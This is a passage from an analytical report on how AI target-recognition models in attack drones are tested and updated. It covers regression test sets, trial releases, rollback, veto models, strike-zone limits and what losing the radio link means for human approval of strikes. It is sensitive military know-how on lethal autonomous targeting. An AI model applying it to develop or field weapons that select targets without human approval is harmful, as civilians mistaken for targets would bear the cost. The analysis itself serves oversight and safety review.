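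Light testing is justified when the software only suggests targets. If a regression makes it miss a truck, the operator may still see it, and a false alarm takes the operator only a moment to check. The model's most serious error hurts someone only if a person also makes a mistake. That protection is weaker when the truck is only a few pixels wide, and an operator who oversees several drones and has just approved 50 correct suggestions is poorly placed to question the next one.

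Losing the link affects this safeguard differently before and after the lock. If the link drops after the lock, the pilot can no longer make the small course corrections that VGI-9 allows while the connection lasts. But a person has already chosen the object, so the software only has to stay on it. The tests have to show that it doesn't switch to something else, and a new recognition model has little effect on that unless the tracker uses the model's classes.

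If the link fails before the pilot has chosen a target, the drone can crash, turn back, wait, or search for a target by itself. If it searches, no person checks the model's suggestions, and that check was the reason the model was only lightly tested.

Some makers are deliberately developing drones that can work without communication. CSIS reports that ZIR is building a system that can find and attack targets inside a specified zone, using missions its crew uploads in advance. The Fourth Law's plan ends with a drone whose pilot only launches it and sets a point on a map, after which it flies, drops its bomb and returns in complete radio silence. Ukrainian forces still want people to make the engagement decisions, according to CSIS. The companies may yet build that in, but a person can't approve a strike while the drone is in radio silence.

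The safeguard works only if the drone cannot attack an object that nobody selected. Makers can write this as a fixed rule in the flight software, outside the trained model. They would need to test the rule thoroughly once, including with the link cut at every stage of the flight, and could then retrain the model without changing the rule. If someone can switch the rule off in the field, the light tests no longer cover how the drone flies.

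### A fixed set of regression tests

The most developed compromise is a fixed set of test images that every new version has to pass. Ukraine's Avengers team has the beginnings of one, a separate set of test images of disguised tanks. CSIS says this set can be used to assess false positives accurately and makes models more reliable, but CSIS publishes no results, and its examples are all military vehicles.

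Such a set could have separate limits for the two kinds of error. A new version might be allowed to miss a few trucks that the old version detected, but not to flag any civilian vehicle that the old version correctly ignored. Strict limits are hard to meet. In the malware experiment, the detector trained with the regression penalty still newly flagged 0.13 per cent of harmless apps at each update. If a truck detector did the same with 1,000 civilian vehicles, only about one update in four would newly flag none of them. Without the penalty, the rate was 0.48 per cent, and fewer than one update in 100 would newly flag none. A maker could raise the confidence threshold until the new false alarms disappear, but the detector would then miss more trucks.

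A fixed test set also becomes less reliable with reuse. If developers try ten versions each week and keep the one that scores best on the same pictures, they increasingly select versions that happen to do well on those pictures. One remedy is for the buyer to hold some of the pictures back. According to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, general American guidance on buying AI already recommends that agencies control their own test data and that the data resemble the conditions of use. It also provides for performance standards that new versions must meet before release. That guidance is not a weapons rule. For weapons, the test data would need fresh civilian and military pictures from the front to stay useful.

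### Small changes and limited retesting

Engineers would like to retest only what a change affects. The white paper on software-defined defence describes the Evidential Tool Bus, a tool that produces a time-stamped record of the evidence for a system's safety each time its makers patch the system, so a reviewer can see what changed and why. The tool's developers have so far validated it only in civilian use. Instead of rerunning every test continuously, *R-BED* (2026) proposes a mixture of calendar reviews, continuous monitoring, scheduled challenges and reassessments triggered by particular events. It labels the benefit of the monitoring scheme a hypothesis.

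Ordinary software has separate parts, so changing the battery warning doesn't affect the tracker. Retraining can change every parameter in a model, so adding a little footage can change its behaviour a lot. *R-BED* therefore treats refreshing the data as a new claim about the system that needs its own evidence. Limited retesting is easier to defend for changes to radio settings or menus. After updating a recognition model, its maker should at least rerun the whole fixed test set, which takes computing time but no flights.

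*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) describes a trial in which Air Sight, an experimental airborne system that detects vehicles, went through a partly automated certification. Monitoring afterwards revealed drift as the system encountered vehicles and conditions missing from its training data. Its developers kept good records of model and dataset versions but had no structured process for updates after certification.

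### Trial releases and the older version

A trial release sends the new version to a few units first. The closest public example is a guidance module that hit its target in every early test launch but in only about half of its first combat strikes.

A trial usually reveals common faults but often misses rare ones. If a new version's hit rate has fallen from 70 to 50 per cent, a trial with 50 drones will usually reveal it. If the version attacks the wrong vehicle once in 100 flights, there is only a 39 per cent chance that this will happen during the same trial, and somebody would have to film the mistake and recognise it. The trial would also endanger people on the roads below.

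Developers could test a new version without letting it fire by running it alongside the old one on drone video that the Ukrainian defence ministry already processes. People would then check only the objects on which the two versions disagree. This could reduce the need for combat trials but not replace them, because the check would miss errors that both versions make, and reconnaissance cameras film the road from different angles than an attacking drone does.

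Keeping the previous version on the drone is easy if its computer has room for a second file, and it lets the crew switch back as soon as a problem appears. The same American guidance on buying AI includes expectations about such rollbacks. But the old version still has the weaknesses that led to the update, and someone has to notice the problem with the new one and tell every unit.

Researchers in other fields use the old and new models together. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes methods that choose between the two models' answers, or combine them, for each input. In the earlier truck example, the old model found 80 trucks and the new one found 85, with 75 in common. A drone that attacks only when both models report a truck finds 75, while one that attacks when either does finds 90. Requiring agreement removes false alarms that only one model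 makes, but two models trained on largely the same footage will share many. Both models also have to run on a cheap module that can barely run one.

That paper's method could be adapted to weekly updates. It leaves the answering model unchanged and adds only the ability to abstain, with a limit on how many correct answers may be lost. On a drone, the tested model would stay the same, and the weekly update would be a small extra model that can veto an attack, for instance because the object looks like a known decoy or a civilian tipper. Such an update can make the drone miss real trucks, but it can't create a new wrong target, so it needs far less testing. It also can't find a truck under a net that the tested model overlooks. The paper tested its method on questions about pictures, and a version for drones would be new.

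### Limits that stay fixed while the model changes

If a commander restricts a drone's attacks to a set area, that limit stays the same when the model is retrained. The number of civilian vehicles the drone can mistake for trucks then depends on the area as well as on the software. In the calculation at the start, a drone passed five civilian vehicles, and with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, about 49 in 1,000 drones attacked one. Over an area with a tenth of that traffic, about 5 would. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would have the same effect, but proving that improvement would take ten times as many trials.

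ZIR's planned missions inside a specified zone are one example of such a limit, and the hand-drawn map in the Swedish demonstration was another. Neither shows how well the limit holds in combat. It depends on the drone's position estimate being accurate, and a drone that has lost satellite navigation and drifted a kilometre or two can attack outside the line while its software places it inside. The limit also helps least against supply trucks far behind the front, where military and civilian traffic share the same roads.

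A fixed list of target classes is a weaker limit than a fixed area. "Truck" may stay on the list in every version, but retraining changes which objects the model puts in that class. After an update with army trucks in civilian colours, the drone attacks more orange civilian tipper trucks. To hold the class steady, the makers would have to test every version on the same pictures of civilian vehicles, so they would need a fixed test set again.
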